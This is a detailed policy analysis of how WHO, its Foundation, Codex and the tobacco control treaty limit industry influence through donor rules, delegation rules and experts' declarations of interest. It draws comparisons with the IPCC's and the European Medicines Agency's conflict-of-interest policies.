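FENSA's funding limits apply to companies that give to WHO. Since 2020 companies have also been able to give to the WHO Foundation, a legally separate Swiss charity that raises money for WHO from businesses, other foundations and wealthy individuals. The foundation's agreement with WHO gives it permission to use WHO's name, allows WHO to revoke that permission, and allows WHO to propose board members, according to *WHO Foundation* (2021).

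The WHO Foundation passes gifts on to WHO with a letter specifying how WHO should use them. Its *Gift Acceptance FAQs* point out that WHO's legal donor is then the Foundation, not the company. The Foundation can also pool several companies' gifts. It has promised to follow FENSA's principles, but these are general aims, such as protecting WHO from undue influence, and are much less specific than the rules on what companies may fund.

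The WHO Foundation's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2021) excludes the tobacco and arms industries and anyone under UN sanctions. Staff assess other donors case by case, weighing a gift's benefits against its risks. An earlier version, from March 2021, also excluded alcohol companies. When a campaign group asked why alcohol was no longer on the list, the Foundation's chief executive, Soni (2021), replied in *Alcohol in WHO Foundation Gift Acceptance Policy* that the reference had been an error and that removing it was "not a change in policy", since FENSA names only tobacco and arms. Soni read FENSA correctly, but it did not prevent the Foundation from being stricter, as WHO had been in its 2019 instructions to staff.

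Two gifts tested the policy. In 2021 the Foundation accepted money from Nestlé, which makes infant formula and had not followed WHO's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes. WHO was "very upset", according to *The WHO Foundation Needs Stronger Safeguards Against Health-Harming Industries* (Leung and Casswell, 2026), and the Foundation then promised to accept only companies that would not compromise WHO's integrity. In 2022 it took US$100,000 from DFS for Covid-19 vaccines. DFS is a duty-free chain that sells alcohol and tobacco and belongs to the luxury and drinks group LVMH.

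The Foundation told Leung and Casswell that DFS was a travel retailer with a wide range of products, not part of the alcohol industry. Leung and Casswell replied that duty-free sales undercut the taxes governments use to reduce smoking and drinking, and that DFS belonged to both industries. Their argument is stronger on tobacco, because FENSA also excludes organisations that further the tobacco industry's interests. But the gift paid for vaccines, not a standard, so the main danger was to WHO's reputation. The Foundation's committee now reviews gifts above US$100,000, so a gift of exactly that amount would reach the committee only if staff flagged a concern.

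Outsiders could examine the DFS gift because the Foundation had published the donor's name. For most of the money in its early years, it had not. Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025), in *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, added up the donations in the Foundation's own published tables:

| Period | Total donations (US$ million) | Share from anonymous donors |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | 28.2 | 33.9% |
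| 2022 | 38.4 | 72.7% |
| 2023 | 16.1 | 87.1% |
| Whole period | 82.8 | 62.3% |

Maani and colleagues also graded the Foundation from A to E on a scale the media organisation openDemocracy devised for think tanks. To suit a global charity, they raised the scale's threshold for naming donors from £5,000 to US$100,000. The Foundation still fell from a B in the first period to a D in the next two, because it named only a minority of its large donors by value. Just under US$40 million, nearly half of all the money, went to the Foundation's running costs. WHO, by contrast, discloses every contributor and what each contribution is for.

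The WHO Foundation's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a response to later press coverage of "dark money", put anonymous gifts at only about 5% of contributions between 2021 and 2024. The two figures can both be right, because the Foundation's includes an extra year and some donors, including the Ford Foundation and ELMA Philanthropies, have since agreed to publish their names. The Foundation also identified its largest previously anonymous donor as the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation, whose money supported running costs and not WHO's programmes. It said it had always known and checked every donor.

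The reply makes a hidden corporate campaign look much less likely. But the public learned the names only after the donors had given, and with their permission. Until then, outsiders had to trust the checks of an organisation that exists to raise money.

The Foundation also argues that its donors supply less than 0.5% of WHO's annual budget. Rachel Bonnifield of the Center for Global Development, a research institute, told US Right to Know that the anonymous money was unlikely to affect WHO's independence, but that it was "unwise to create poor optics of this kind". She seems right about the independence of WHO as a whole, but a small gift can matter a great deal to one department. Meta, for instance, gave money through the Foundation for WHO's work on communications and digital health while critics were blaming social media companies for spreading health misinformation. FENSA's test of dependence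 applies to the programme a company supports, and the Foundation's donors should face the same test.

### Codex and its own rules

WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) jointly run Codex, a food standards body that FENSA does not cover. Countries can ignore Codex standards, but World Trade Organization agreements have recognised them since 1995, so a country with stricter rules may face a trade challenge. Poorer countries often copy the standards word for word. Food companies therefore have good reason to attend Codex meetings.

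Observers at Codex can do more than non-State actors at WHO. GFI, a nonprofit that is itself a Codex observer, writes in *Our role in contributing to Codex standards for alternative proteins* that observers speak after the member states, circulate papers and can join the working groups that draft texts. An organisation in official relations with WHO or FAO receives observer status at Codex once it fills in the application form, so a trade association that can only make statements at the World Health Assembly can help write a food standard.

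Companies can also join national delegations if their governments agree. Each delegation has one vote, which any of its members may cast when representing the country, according to *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*. Delegations vote only when they cannot reach consensus, so most of a delegate's influence comes from discussion, in which company employees can take part on a government's behalf.

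*Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) counts who attended the Codex labelling committee between 2016 and 2023, while the committee was writing guidelines for front-of-pack nutrition labels. Industry representatives made up 16.1% of national delegates, more than health ministries (13.5%) or civil society groups (0.9%). Most of the rest came from other ministries, such as trade and agriculture. Industry representatives also made up 84.2% of observers.

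Industry's share of delegations varied widely between countries. About six countries, on average, filled at least half their delegation with industry representatives, and Boatwright and colleagues found that only industry represented Costa Rica, Mozambique and Malaysia. Costa Rica also co-chaired the online group that drafted the guidelines with New Zealand, although the people who ran that group may not have been those who attended the meetings. In the discussions, commercial groups supported positive labels such as "low in salt", opposed warnings about high sugar and asked for exemptions for baby foods and sports foods.

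Other counts also found a large industry presence. *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* counted delegates and observers together for 2019 and found that industry made up a third of participants in the labelling committee and over 40% in the nutrition committee. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* covered all 225 organisations with observer status, whether or not they attended, and classed 140 as representing industry and 13 as representing the public interest.

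Codex Alimentarius' *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* answers that observers contribute expertise but "final decisions are taken by members' delegations", which governments appoint. Codex also argues that it would have little authority if it did not welcome observers' contributions. Companies know how food behaves in a factory or on a shelf, and Codex has a mandate to promote fair trade as well as to protect consumers' health. Its defence works reasonably well for observers, because governments can hear their advice and reject it, but not for industry representatives inside the delegations, who belong to the groups that take the final decisions.

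IBFAN has campaigned for years to keep for-profit companies off government delegations, and in July 2026 it objected that a manager from the formula maker Abbott Nutrition had sat on the United States delegation. It has also asked Codex to include stricter conflict-of-interest safeguards in its 2026–2031 plan. A milder reform would require governments to publish each delegate's employer and who paid for the trip. This would cost governments very little, and they could still choose their own delegates. WHO could adopt it too, since FENSA does not apply to national delegations at the World Health Assembly either.

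## How the tobacco treaty keeps the industry out

The limits on money, staff and meetings apply to companies that WHO is willing to work with. Governments took a much stricter approach to tobacco. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), which they adopted in 2003, requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry, and they have since added rules to keep tobacco companies out of the treaty's meetings. FENSA's tobacco ban covers only WHO's dealings, whereas the treaty also applies to national governments.

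### What the companies' files revealed

Much of the case for excluding tobacco companies comes from their internal documents. Lawsuits in the United States forced them to release millions of pages. In 1999 an internal report to WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, described evidence in the files of efforts to block health policy and cut funding for tobacco control across the UN. Brundtland appointed four outside experts to investigate, and WHO published their report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities*, in 2000.

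The experts found that tobacco companies saw WHO as one of their leading enemies. In November 1988, Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, to plan the following year. Their plan listed 26 threats to the industry, with WHO's tobacco programme first. Over the years, companies tried to shrink WHO's tobacco budget, turn other UN agencies against WHO and persuade developing countries that smoking was a concern for rich countries.

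Tobacco companies often worked through people and groups that looked independent. They secretly paid a temporary adviser to a WHO committee on pesticide safety. Another paid consultant attacked WHO in the media without revealing the connection, and obtained a seat on a WHO committee. One industry document described an international association of tobacco growers as a "front" for the companies' lobbying of WHO on behalf of developing countries. When WHO's cancer agency studied passive smoking, scientists who concealed their industry ties approached its researchers to learn about the study's design and early results.

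WHO had few defences against the tobacco industry. Its conflict-of-interest rules for staff filled two pages and, as the experts understood them, did not cover temporary advisers or members of expert committees. Only the most senior officials had to declare their financial interests every year.

The companies wrote the files themselves, so the files are unusually good evidence of what the companies intended, but weaker evidence of what they achieved. The experts concluded that some tactics had influenced WHO and others had not, and in some cases they could not tell. They had searched only part of the archive and interviewed few people, but thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had done significant harm. David Davies, a Philip Morris vice-president, disputed this. He told Swissinfo, in *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*, that nothing in the report showed the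 company had obstructed WHO's work, though it had probably been "too aggressive" in the past.

The experts wanted WHO to turn away employees and advisers with substantial financial ties to tobacco, unless their contribution was essential. They also recommended that WHO refuse staff on loan from the industry and bar former employees from lobbying it on behalf of tobacco companies for two years.

The experts had trouble deciding who counted as the tobacco industry. State monopolies, farmers and shopkeepers all sell tobacco, and the big manufacturers also owned food companies and financed trade groups. If WHO's rules covered only the manufacturers, the companies would try to influence WHO through the other groups, as they had before. But rules that covered everyone with a connection to tobacco would include many people who had never tried to influence WHO. The experts left the definition open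 and asked for flexible rules, and governments are still arguing about whom the rules should cover.

### Article 5.3 and "national law"

Article 5.3 of the treaty, a single sentence, requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests" when they set it and carry it out. The duty binds the treaty's members, known as Parties, which include about nine in ten countries. It does not bind the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it.

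The sentence ends with the words "in accordance with national law", which let each government carry out the duty through its own legal system. This is reasonable in itself, since a country whose constitution protects the right to petition ministers could hardly stop a cigarette company from writing to one.

Companies have interpreted the phrase much more broadly. According to Reuters' *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017), supporters of the industry argue that if a country's law allows lobbying, companies may lobby that country's treaty delegates. This stretches the text too far, because a government with no lobbying law could then meet its duty by doing nothing. But Article 5.3 lists no measures that a government must adopt, so it is hard to prove that a government has broken it.

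### The 2008 guidelines

The Conference of the Parties (COP), which governs the treaty, meets about every two years. In 2008 it adopted the WHO FCTC *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* to explain what the duty should involve. The guidelines are advice that governments "are encouraged" to follow as far as possible under their own law.

The treaty's guidelines are based on the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy, because tobacco is addictive and kills its users. A cigarette company loses customers whenever tobacco policy succeeds, whereas a food company might make as much money from a healthier product. If the premise is right, there is little point in weighing benefits against risks case by case, as WHO does with other companies.

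The recommendations that do most to keep the industry out are these:

- Officials should deal with the industry only when, and as far as, this is strictly necessary to regulate it and its products (recommendation 2.1).
- They should make any necessary contact transparent and hold it in public where possible, for example through hearings and published records (2.2).
- Governments should not let anyone who works for the industry, or for an entity furthering its interests, join a body or advisory group that sets or carries out tobacco control or public health policy (4.8).
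- They should not put such people on delegations to the COP (4.9).
- They should also keep representatives of state-owned tobacco companies off those delegations (8.3).

Suppose a health ministry wants larger warnings on cigarette packs and needs to know how long manufacturers would take to change their printing. It could ask them at a public hearing, or meet them and publish the minutes. But it should not accept a voluntary code in place of the regulation, appoint a company lawyer to the committee that advises on it, or let the companies draft it. The guidelines apply to every branch of government that can affect tobacco policy, so a finance ministry working on cigarette tax should follow them too.

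Recommendation 8.3 deals with an institutional conflict of interest. A government that owns a cigarette maker earns money from the product it is supposed to discourage. Under the guidelines, the government should separate tobacco policy from the management of the company, but it does not have to sell the company.

Regulators can keep companies out of policymaking and still get information from them. Under the guidelines, governments should require companies to report their production, revenue, marketing and lobbying, and penalise false information. In 2010 the COP also advised governments to make manufacturers disclose the design features of their products, including test results, and to check compliance in government or independent laboratories, according to Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*, a page on a University of Bath website that tracks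 the industry.

Requiring companies by law to supply data, without giving them a say over policy in return, partly addresses what Berman calls information capture, where a regulator depends on companies for its facts. The regulator must still know what to ask for and be able to check the answers. That is easier for cigarettes, which independent scientists have studied for decades, than for a nicotine product that came out last year.

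### Who may enter the COP

The Parties have more control over their own meetings than over what happens in each other's countries. International nongovernmental organisations can apply to be observers if their aims fit the "spirit, purpose and principles" of the treaty. Since 2018 the COP's rules have also barred an organisation from becoming an observer if it works in only one country, has accepted tobacco money, has a vested interest in the industry or is affiliated with it.

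The Bureau, a small group of officers whom the COP elects, checks applications for observer status and recommends whether to accept them. In 2025 eight nongovernmental organisations applied, and the Bureau recommended rejecting seven, including the Turkish Green Crescent Society and No More Butts, according to WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025). It supported only Economics for Health, a research group at Johns Hopkins University.

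The treaty secretariat published the names of the rejected applicants, whereas WHO does not have to list refusals in its own register. But the secretariat gave the reasons for all seven rejections together, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular group had taken tobacco money or worked in only one country. That is unfair to any applicant with no link to the industry.

Tobacco companies have also tried to get in as members of the public. Vera Luiza da Costa e Silva, who then headed the treaty secretariat, told Reuters that executives had used public badges to enter the venue and later borrowed badges from delegates they knew. The COP responded by barring the public from its 2014 meeting in Moscow. Tobacco representatives registered as journalists at the 2018 meeting, according to *Parties should submit Declaration-of-Interest forms to protect against industry interference* (2025), a guide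 for delegates by the campaign group Corporate Accountability.

Government delegations were a harder problem. In 2016 the Parties failed to agree on whether to refuse entry to government delegates with industry ties, or even to ask them to sign a declaration of interest. The secretariat's paper for the next meeting, WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018), proposed a compromise in which government delegates could voluntarily sign a form stating, among other things, that they had not worked for the tobacco industry in the past five years. The international development news site Devex called this a loophole because only nongovernmental organisations would have to submit the form.

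The COP's October 2018 decision was firmer. It requires declarations from observers, the media and the public, according to Corporate Accountability's *Maximizing transparency and tobacco industry accountability*. Governments must also make a statement, but a much weaker one. The COP also adopted a code of conduct for its officers, who must declare their interests once elected, according to WHO's *Strengthening synergies between the World Health Assembly and the Conference*.

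| Who | What they must submit |
|---|---|
| Government delegations of Parties | One statement by the government that it "has observed Article 5.3" and "has been mindful of" recommendations 4.9 and 8.3; individual forms are optional |
| Observer organisations | A declaration of interest |
| Journalists and members of the public | A declaration of interest |
| Elected officers of the COP | A declaration of interest, plus compliance with a code of conduct |

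The strictest duties therefore fall on people who have no part in the decision. Members of the public who attend must declare any tobacco ties, but delegates who negotiate the text need not do so personally. A government can also be "mindful of" a recommendation without following it. Still, the COP asks more of its members than WHO or Codex does, since neither requires governments to reveal their delegates' industry ties.

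It is hard to find out how many governments comply. At the COP's tenth session, in 2024, countries from three of WHO's six regions (Africa, the Americas and South-East Asia) urged the rest to join them in submitting declarations, which suggests that many others had not. The secretariat's report for the eleventh session, WHO FCTC's *Credentials of participants* (2025), lists nearly 160 Parties whose credentials were in order but does not record which of them had made the Article 5.3 statement, so readers cannot calculate a compliance rate from it. The secretariat could easily fix this by publishing each statement beside the delegates' names.

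### Philip Morris International's campaign

A Reuters investigation showed how a company could try to influence the treaty talks without entering the hall. Reuters obtained thousands of pages of internal papers from Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro and other brands outside the United States. PMI set up a coordinating room with 42 seats for the 2014 COP in Moscow. On the last day, PMI executive Chris Koddermann congratulated a team of 33 on weakening or blocking several proposals.

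One proposal concerned trade agreements, which tobacco companies use to challenge health laws. An early draft included a request that governments support keeping tobacco out of such agreements. The final decision contained only a reminder that they could consider public health when negotiating. Koddermann called this "a tremendous outcome".

At the next COP, near New Delhi in 2016, executives from other tobacco companies queued openly for credentials. PMI's team stayed at a hotel about an hour away and sent vans to collect delegates. A Reuters journalist saw a senior member of Vietnam's delegation leave the conference centre and get into a van with a PMI executive. PMI confirmed it had met Vietnamese delegates to discuss policy, and argued the meetings complied with Vietnam's laws and the company's own procedures.

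These meetings are hard to reconcile with the guidelines, because Vietnam did not need to meet a company secretly during a treaty negotiation to regulate it. Another PMI executive, Andrew Cave, told Reuters that delegates avoided meeting the company openly because they feared being "named and shamed". Strict rules may therefore have led some delegates to meet the company secretly, which is a real drawback, though the guidelines do allow necessary meetings as long as officials disclose them.

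The COP's decision-making also helps a company that can win over only a few governments. The treaty has a voting procedure, but the COP has never used it and decides by consensus, according to GSTHR, a project that promotes alternatives to smoking. One delegation can therefore hold up a proposal that nearly all the others support.

Reuters could not establish how much PMI's work changed the results. In Moscow, Vietnam often took the same positions as the company, but the documents do not show how PMI won, and an executive writing to the team had reason to give it the credit. Nuntavarn Vichit-Vadakan, a Thai delegate who chaired one of the Moscow committees, told Reuters that delegates genuinely disagreed and that lobbying would not have decided the outcome. PMI also lost some fights. In Uganda, one of its executives lobbied President Yoweri Museveni in person against a strict tobacco bill,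 but Museveni signed it.

The documents show more clearly that PMI wanted more delegates from outside health agencies. Reuters counted more than six health delegates for every finance-related delegate in 2006, and just over three in 2016. In *Towards ‘a balanced delegation’ or enhancing global health governance*, Plotnikova, Hill and colleagues (2018) studied the official records of COP meetings and also found that the share of delegates from health ministries and national tobacco-control offices was shrinking.

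Cave confirmed that PMI tried to persuade governments to change their delegations. He argued that health officials were not equipped to handle tax, smuggling and trade law, and he had a point, since the treaty covers tobacco taxes and the illicit trade. Da Costa e Silva did not object to trade officials as long as they put health first, but Recommendation 4.9 does not exclude officials who prioritize tobacco revenue.

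Other companies besides PMI were involved. Before the 2012 COP, four large manufacturers formed an informal group to oppose tobacco tax proposals. Corporate Accountability also cites research on questionable payments by British American Tobacco in ten African countries, apparently to influence treaty delegations.

The secretariat had few resources to respond with. In 2017 it had 19 staff, spent less than US$6 million a year on average and had budgeted under US$460,000 over two years to support Article 5.3. PMI had about 600 corporate affairs executives in 2015. Da Costa e Silva learned of the size of PMI's Moscow operation only when Reuters described the documents to her.

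### COP11 and lobbying at home

By the eleventh COP (COP11), in Geneva in November 2025, much of the fight over industry influence had moved to national capitals. A company that cannot enter the conference can still try to shape a government's position before the delegation leaves home. This had very different results in Honduras and Brazil.

In Honduras, the foreign ministry invited British American Tobacco, PMI and PMI's local subsidiary to a meeting between the government and the private sector. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, the government stated on its website that the meeting was meant to coordinate the country's position at COP11, and companies had until 20 September to send in their contributions. A ban on company employees in delegations does not prevent this, because companies can help write a delegation's instructions without joining it. Recommendation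 2.1 does cover it, and it is hard to see why Honduras needed manufacturers' help to decide its position on regulating them. The government did at least announce the meeting. Tobacco Tactics does not establish what the companies submitted or whether it changed Honduras's position.

Brazil is a large tobacco grower, and the industry campaigned there for months. Its representatives attended a public meeting in the lower house of parliament in July and discussed COP11 in the agriculture ministry's tobacco chamber. In September SindiTabaco, an industry union, put its case at an open meeting of the national commission that carries out the treaty, and cited the 138,000 farmers who depended on the crop. A group of politicians and tobacco representatives then travelled to Geneva. The COP refused them entry, but they met Brazil's ambassador to the UN there several times.

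Brazil's delegation nevertheless put forward the stricter of two competing proposals on e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products. It encouraged governments to take further measures against nicotine addiction. *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) describes the other proposal, from Saint Kitts and Nevis, as closer to the industry's arguments. Intense lobbying at home therefore did not capture Brazil's position, although it may have softened it in ways outsiders cannot see. The September meeting was also close to what the guidelines recommend, because the industry argued its case openly to officials who were free to reject it.

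After hours of debate the COP could not agree on either proposal, and it postponed the subject to its next meeting, in Armenia in 2027. A proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters also failed. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public health organisation, told Sassmannshausen that industry interference had been unprecedented and that the make-up of delegations was "a bit out of control". Quan may be right, but the failed negotiation does not prove it, because some governments have farmers to protect and would resist strict rules without any prompting from a cigarette company. The meeting did agree to call for stronger laws on the industry's liability and to have governments consider new measures, such as banning cigarette sales to younger generations.

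### The objections of growers, vapers and harm-reduction advocates

Tobacco growers object that the COP makes decisions about their livelihoods without hearing them. Before COP11, an Indian farmers' federation, FAIFA, called growers "victims of policy decisions taken without their voice". The growers' international association makes the same complaint, though cigarette manufacturers set it up and run it. Not every group that speaks for farmers is an industry front. The Federation of Free Farmers, which represents rural workers in the Philippines, also praised its country's delegation for defending farmers, and Tobacco Tactics records no industry funding for it.

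Farmers can put their case to their own governments, as they did in Brazil, and those governments can decide how much weight to give it. In 2016 the COP urged Parties to involve those affected when helping growers move to other crops, while keeping Article 5.3 in mind. This seems a fair answer as long as farmers get a hearing at home. It is less convincing in a country where the only organised growers' group belongs to the manufacturers, because individual farmers there have no independent way to be heard.

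People who vape make a similar complaint. Mark Oates, who founded the campaign group We Vape, asked how an international body could exclude the media and the public and still influence policy in almost 200 countries. The COP's defenders reply that tobacco executives had abused public access, and that many consumer groups receive industry money. For example, the Consumer Choice Center, which has received tobacco funding, created the World Vapers' Alliance. The Center also paid Oates's consultancy more than US$800,000 in 2023 and 2024.

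The reply works less well for groups without such links. CAPHRA, a coalition of harm-reduction advocates in Asia and the Pacific, describes itself as unfunded and argues that officials misuse Article 5.3 to shut out independent consumers and experts. Its director has spoken at an industry-funded forum, which is not the same as taking the industry's money. The COP's criteria are based on funding and affiliation, so an unfunded group should pass them. But an observer's aims must also fit the treaty's principles, and "working to further" the industry's interests could describe someone who merely agrees with a company. WHO staff have struggled with almost the same phrase in FENSA. The rule is much easier to defend when it excludes people for their ties rather than their opinions.

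The COP could also make its proceedings more open without giving companies any influence, and it already does so in part. WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025), a page for COP11, links to verbatim records of the plenary meetings, so people who could not attend can check what their government argued there. But the records appear too late for citizens to object before a decision is made.

Harm-reduction advocates make the more basic objection that vapes and nicotine pouches are much safer than cigarettes, that smokers should switch to them, and that the treaty shuts out the people who know most about these products. If they are right, the premise of an irreconcilable conflict is weaker than it was in 2008. A company that profits by moving smokers to a less harmful product shares some interests with a health ministry, even if it also wants to sell nicotine to people who have never smoked.

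The treaty secretariat rejected this reasoning in *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (WHO FCTC, 2025). It called the industry's "harm reduction" claims unproven and a way to market new products and avoid regulation. It also cited a UN human rights expert, who traced the distrust of these claims to the industry's long record of hiding the risks of smoking. The COP has asked governments to protect tobacco policy from e-cigarette interests as well.

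The secretariat's reply is a good reason to distrust what companies say about their own products, but it does not settle whether the products are safer, which independent researchers can study. A government could accept that vaping is less harmful than smoking and still refuse to let PMI help write the rules, especially since cigarettes remain the industry's main product. Harm-reduction advocates often treat the products' safety and the industry's role in rule-making as a single issue, and so do some of their opponents.

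### Fairer decisions and better policy

Supporters of exclusion usually claim that it protects decisions from improper influence and that it leads to stronger tobacco policy. The first claim has reasonable support. The industry's own files show a serious threat, and the COP has kept openly affiliated groups out of the room. The rules also give officials a good reason to turn down meetings, and they let journalists and campaigners call a secret meeting a breach. But they protect the COP much better than they protect the delegations, which make the decisions.

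The second claim is harder to test. Reuters cites an estimate by Georgetown University researchers that strict tobacco measures led more than 53 million people in 88 countries to stop smoking between 2007 and 2014. This is evidence that the measures WHO recommends, such as smoking bans and higher taxes, work, but it does not show that governments adopted them because they had kept the industry away.

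Plotnikova and colleagues found that countries that took part in the COP tended to have stronger tobacco policies. Attendance was strongly correlated with bans on tobacco advertising among low-income countries, and moderately correlated with tobacco taxes among high-income and lower-middle-income countries. Attending may help officials learn from one another, but governments that already care about tobacco control are also more likely to send someone. The study measured attendance, not how well countries applied Article 5.3, so it cannot show what excluding the industry contributed.

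Campaigners also publish a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which scores governments on how well they follow the Article 5.3 guidelines. The index is useful for comparing countries' safeguards, but it does not measure what those safeguards achieved. A better test would compare the later tobacco laws of countries that adopted strict limits on industry contact with those of similar countries that did not. Researchers would have to allow for how committed each government already was to tobacco control, since a health minister who wants a tough law may well introduce limits on contact too.

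The lack of such a test is a weak reason to let tobacco companies back in. Governments lose little by excluding them, because independent scientists already know a great deal about smoking and regulators can order companies to hand over most of the rest. Governments would lose far more from the same ban where companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, as AI developers do, and where the aim is to make the product safer rather than just reduce its use.

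## How expert advisers declare interests and what happens next

An inhaler maker cannot help draft WHO's asthma guideline, but WHO could still invite a professor who owns shares in that company. Expert advisers serve as individuals, so the screening of organisations does not cover them. WHO relies instead on declarations of interest, in which advisers list the ties that could bias their advice.

### How WHO handles a declaration

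The procedure comes from staff guidelines that WHO amended in 2014, and WHO's manual still refers departments to them. Anyone who gives WHO independent advice in a personal capacity must complete the form before WHO sends a formal invitation or signs a contract, and WHO bars anyone who refuses. The rule covers members of expert committees, the temporary advisers who write papers for them, and outside reviewers of a draft guideline.

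Some people at the same meetings need not declare interests. WHO's summary sheet for staff, *Is a Declaration of Interests Required?* (2014), exempts observers at the World Health Assembly and government delegates, whom FENSA does not cover either. The guidelines also exempt industry spokespeople at expert meetings, because everyone knows whom they represent.

The WHO (2020) form covers perceived as well as real conflicts, as FENSA does. Jobs, consulting, research funding, investments and patents all count. Under WHO's guidance on the form, a consultant must name each client and state the dates, subject and income. Advisers must also declare the relevant interests of a spouse, partner or child, and must say if they know that the outcome would affect an employer or close colleague with whom they share substantial interests.

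WHO invites experts for their views, so a strong opinion is not necessarily a conflict of interest. It can become one if the adviser leads an organisation that has repeatedly taken a fixed public position on the question. Every adviser must disclose work for the tobacco industry, but WHO does not automatically disqualify them for it, even though it refuses to deal with tobacco companies.

WHO treats interests from the previous four years as current. It has no automatic monetary cutoff, but staff consider whether a financial interest exceeds US$5,000. In its public summaries, WHO calls a shareholding above that amount "significant".

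The officer organising the meeting usually reads the form first, alongside the adviser's CV. If the interests are trivial or unrelated to the work, the officer records this and WHO can send the invitation. Otherwise the officer discusses the case with the department's head and technical staff. They consider how much the interest is worth, how closely it relates to the subject, and whether it belongs to the adviser or only to the adviser's institution. They weigh the interest against the available safeguards and ask whether someone else could supply the same expertise.

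If the interest is potentially significant, WHO has three options:

- The adviser takes part fully, but WHO discloses the interest to the other participants and in the published report. This suits relatively minor interests.
- The adviser misses the affected part of the work, the decision-making, or both. WHO discloses the interest here too.
- The adviser does not take part at all.

The guidelines suggest asking whether a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" might conclude that the interest had tainted the work. If so, WHO should limit the adviser's role or exclude the adviser, not merely disclose the tie.

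The main weakness is that the department that wants the adviser's help also assesses the adviser. It has to consult WHO's ethics office only if it is unsure. The guidelines also make it harder to exclude an adviser than to admit one. Staff should always consult an Assistant Director-General, or the regional equivalent, before excluding an adviser completely, but they don't have to do so before admitting one with a declared conflict.

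WHO keeps the forms confidential and publishes only summaries of the relevant interests. For committees that develop norms and standards, it publishes candidates' names and short biographies before the first meeting and gives the public at least two weeks to report anything a candidate may have left out. But the guidelines do not require these biographies to list the declared interests, so people have to look for missing ties without knowing which ones WHO has already seen. A department can ask for a waiver, and the Director-General's office decides whether to grant it.

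At least one other UN body, the telecommunications agency ITU, has adapted the form for an expert panel on artificial intelligence for health.

### An adviser with shares and a research grant

Suppose WHO wants Dr Lund, an asthma specialist, to join the group writing its guideline on inhalers. Lund owns US$8,000 of shares in a company that makes inhalers. The company also gives Lund's university US$60,000 a year, which pays for Lund's research on air pollution and asthma.

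The shares are the more serious problem. They are worth more than US$5,000, they belong to Lund personally, and the guideline could affect their price. The grant goes to the university and pays for research on a different subject, but Lund's project depends on it and the company could withdraw it.

WHO could let Lund present evidence on asthma and answer questions, then have Lund leave before the group discusses which inhalers to recommend. The report would disclose a significant shareholding and the research funding. If nearly every agenda item concerned the choice of inhaler, Lund would have little to do, and WHO should find someone else. Lund could not chair the group in any case, because the guidelines require a chair with no real or perceived conflict.

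Lund might offer to sell the shares. That would remove the financial incentive, but Lund would still have to declare them for four years, and WHO would have to decide whether they still mattered. A more lenient officer might require only disclosure and let Lund take part in everything, reasoning that US$8,000 is a minor sum for a senior doctor. The guidelines would allow that too, although it is hard to see why WHO should accept the risk when so many other doctors treat asthma.

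### The climate panel and the medicines agency

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. Its conflict-of-interest policy, IPCC (2024), covers the panel's leaders, the main authors and review editors of its reports, and their professional support staff. The panel separates conflicts from opinions more sharply than WHO does. It expects authors to hold different views and tries to balance those views within each team. A conflict exists only where someone "could secure a direct and material gain" from a report. According to an IPCC background paper, an outside review had recommended this distinction, along with confidential forms.

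Authors submit a form before they start work, and the elected scientists who run that part of the assessment review it. A separate Conflict of Interest Committee examines candidates for the panel's leadership, decides cases that those scientists refer to it, and hears authors' requests for a review. Its members are the panel's elected executives and two legal experts from the UN's environment and weather agencies. Senior insiders therefore judge their colleagues, though they must step aside from their own cases.

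An author with a conflict can usually resolve it by selling an investment or withdrawing from the affected discussions. If neither would work, the committee can still keep an author who makes a "unique contribution", if the panel can stop the conflict from harming the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. This exception is sensible because outsiders learn about the cases that should worry them most. But they cannot check the cases that reviewers considered harmless, and the secretariat destroys the forms five years after the assessment cycle ends.

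The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, leaves much less to individual judgement. The *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), in force since May 2025, has tables listing the restriction for each type of interest and each role. People who currently work for a drug company or own shares in one cannot take part in any of the agency's scientific work. Someone running a company's clinical trial of a medicine can sit on a committee, but cannot take part in its work on that medicine or any other medicine for the same condition.

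Former employees, consultants and trial investigators face narrower restrictions for three years. Chairs face stricter restrictions than ordinary members. A member who intends to take a job with a company must tell EMA immediately, even before signing a contract, and EMA then stops all of that member's work. Two members reported such plans in 2025, according to EMA's annual report on independence, *2025* (2026).

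| | WHO | Climate panel | Medicines agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past interests | Counts the previous four years | Counts only current interests | Restricts former employees, consultants and investigators for three years, but not former shareholders |
| Who assesses the form | The department that wants the advice | Elected scientists, with a committee for leaders and difficult cases | The agency's staff, using published tables |
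| What the public sees | Names of some candidates and summaries of relevant interests | Only conflicts that the panel tolerates as exceptions | Every expert's declaration and CV, plus restrictions in the minutes |
| How it uses an expert with a serious conflict | Hears the expert, then excludes them from the decision | Can make an exception for a "unique contribution" | Can invite the expert as a witness |

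EMA would bar Lund from everything while Lund held the shares, whether they were worth US$8,000 or US$80. Once Lund had sold them, EMA would no longer count them. The grant would not stop Lund from being an ordinary committee member, but Lund could not lead the assessment of any of that company's medicines.

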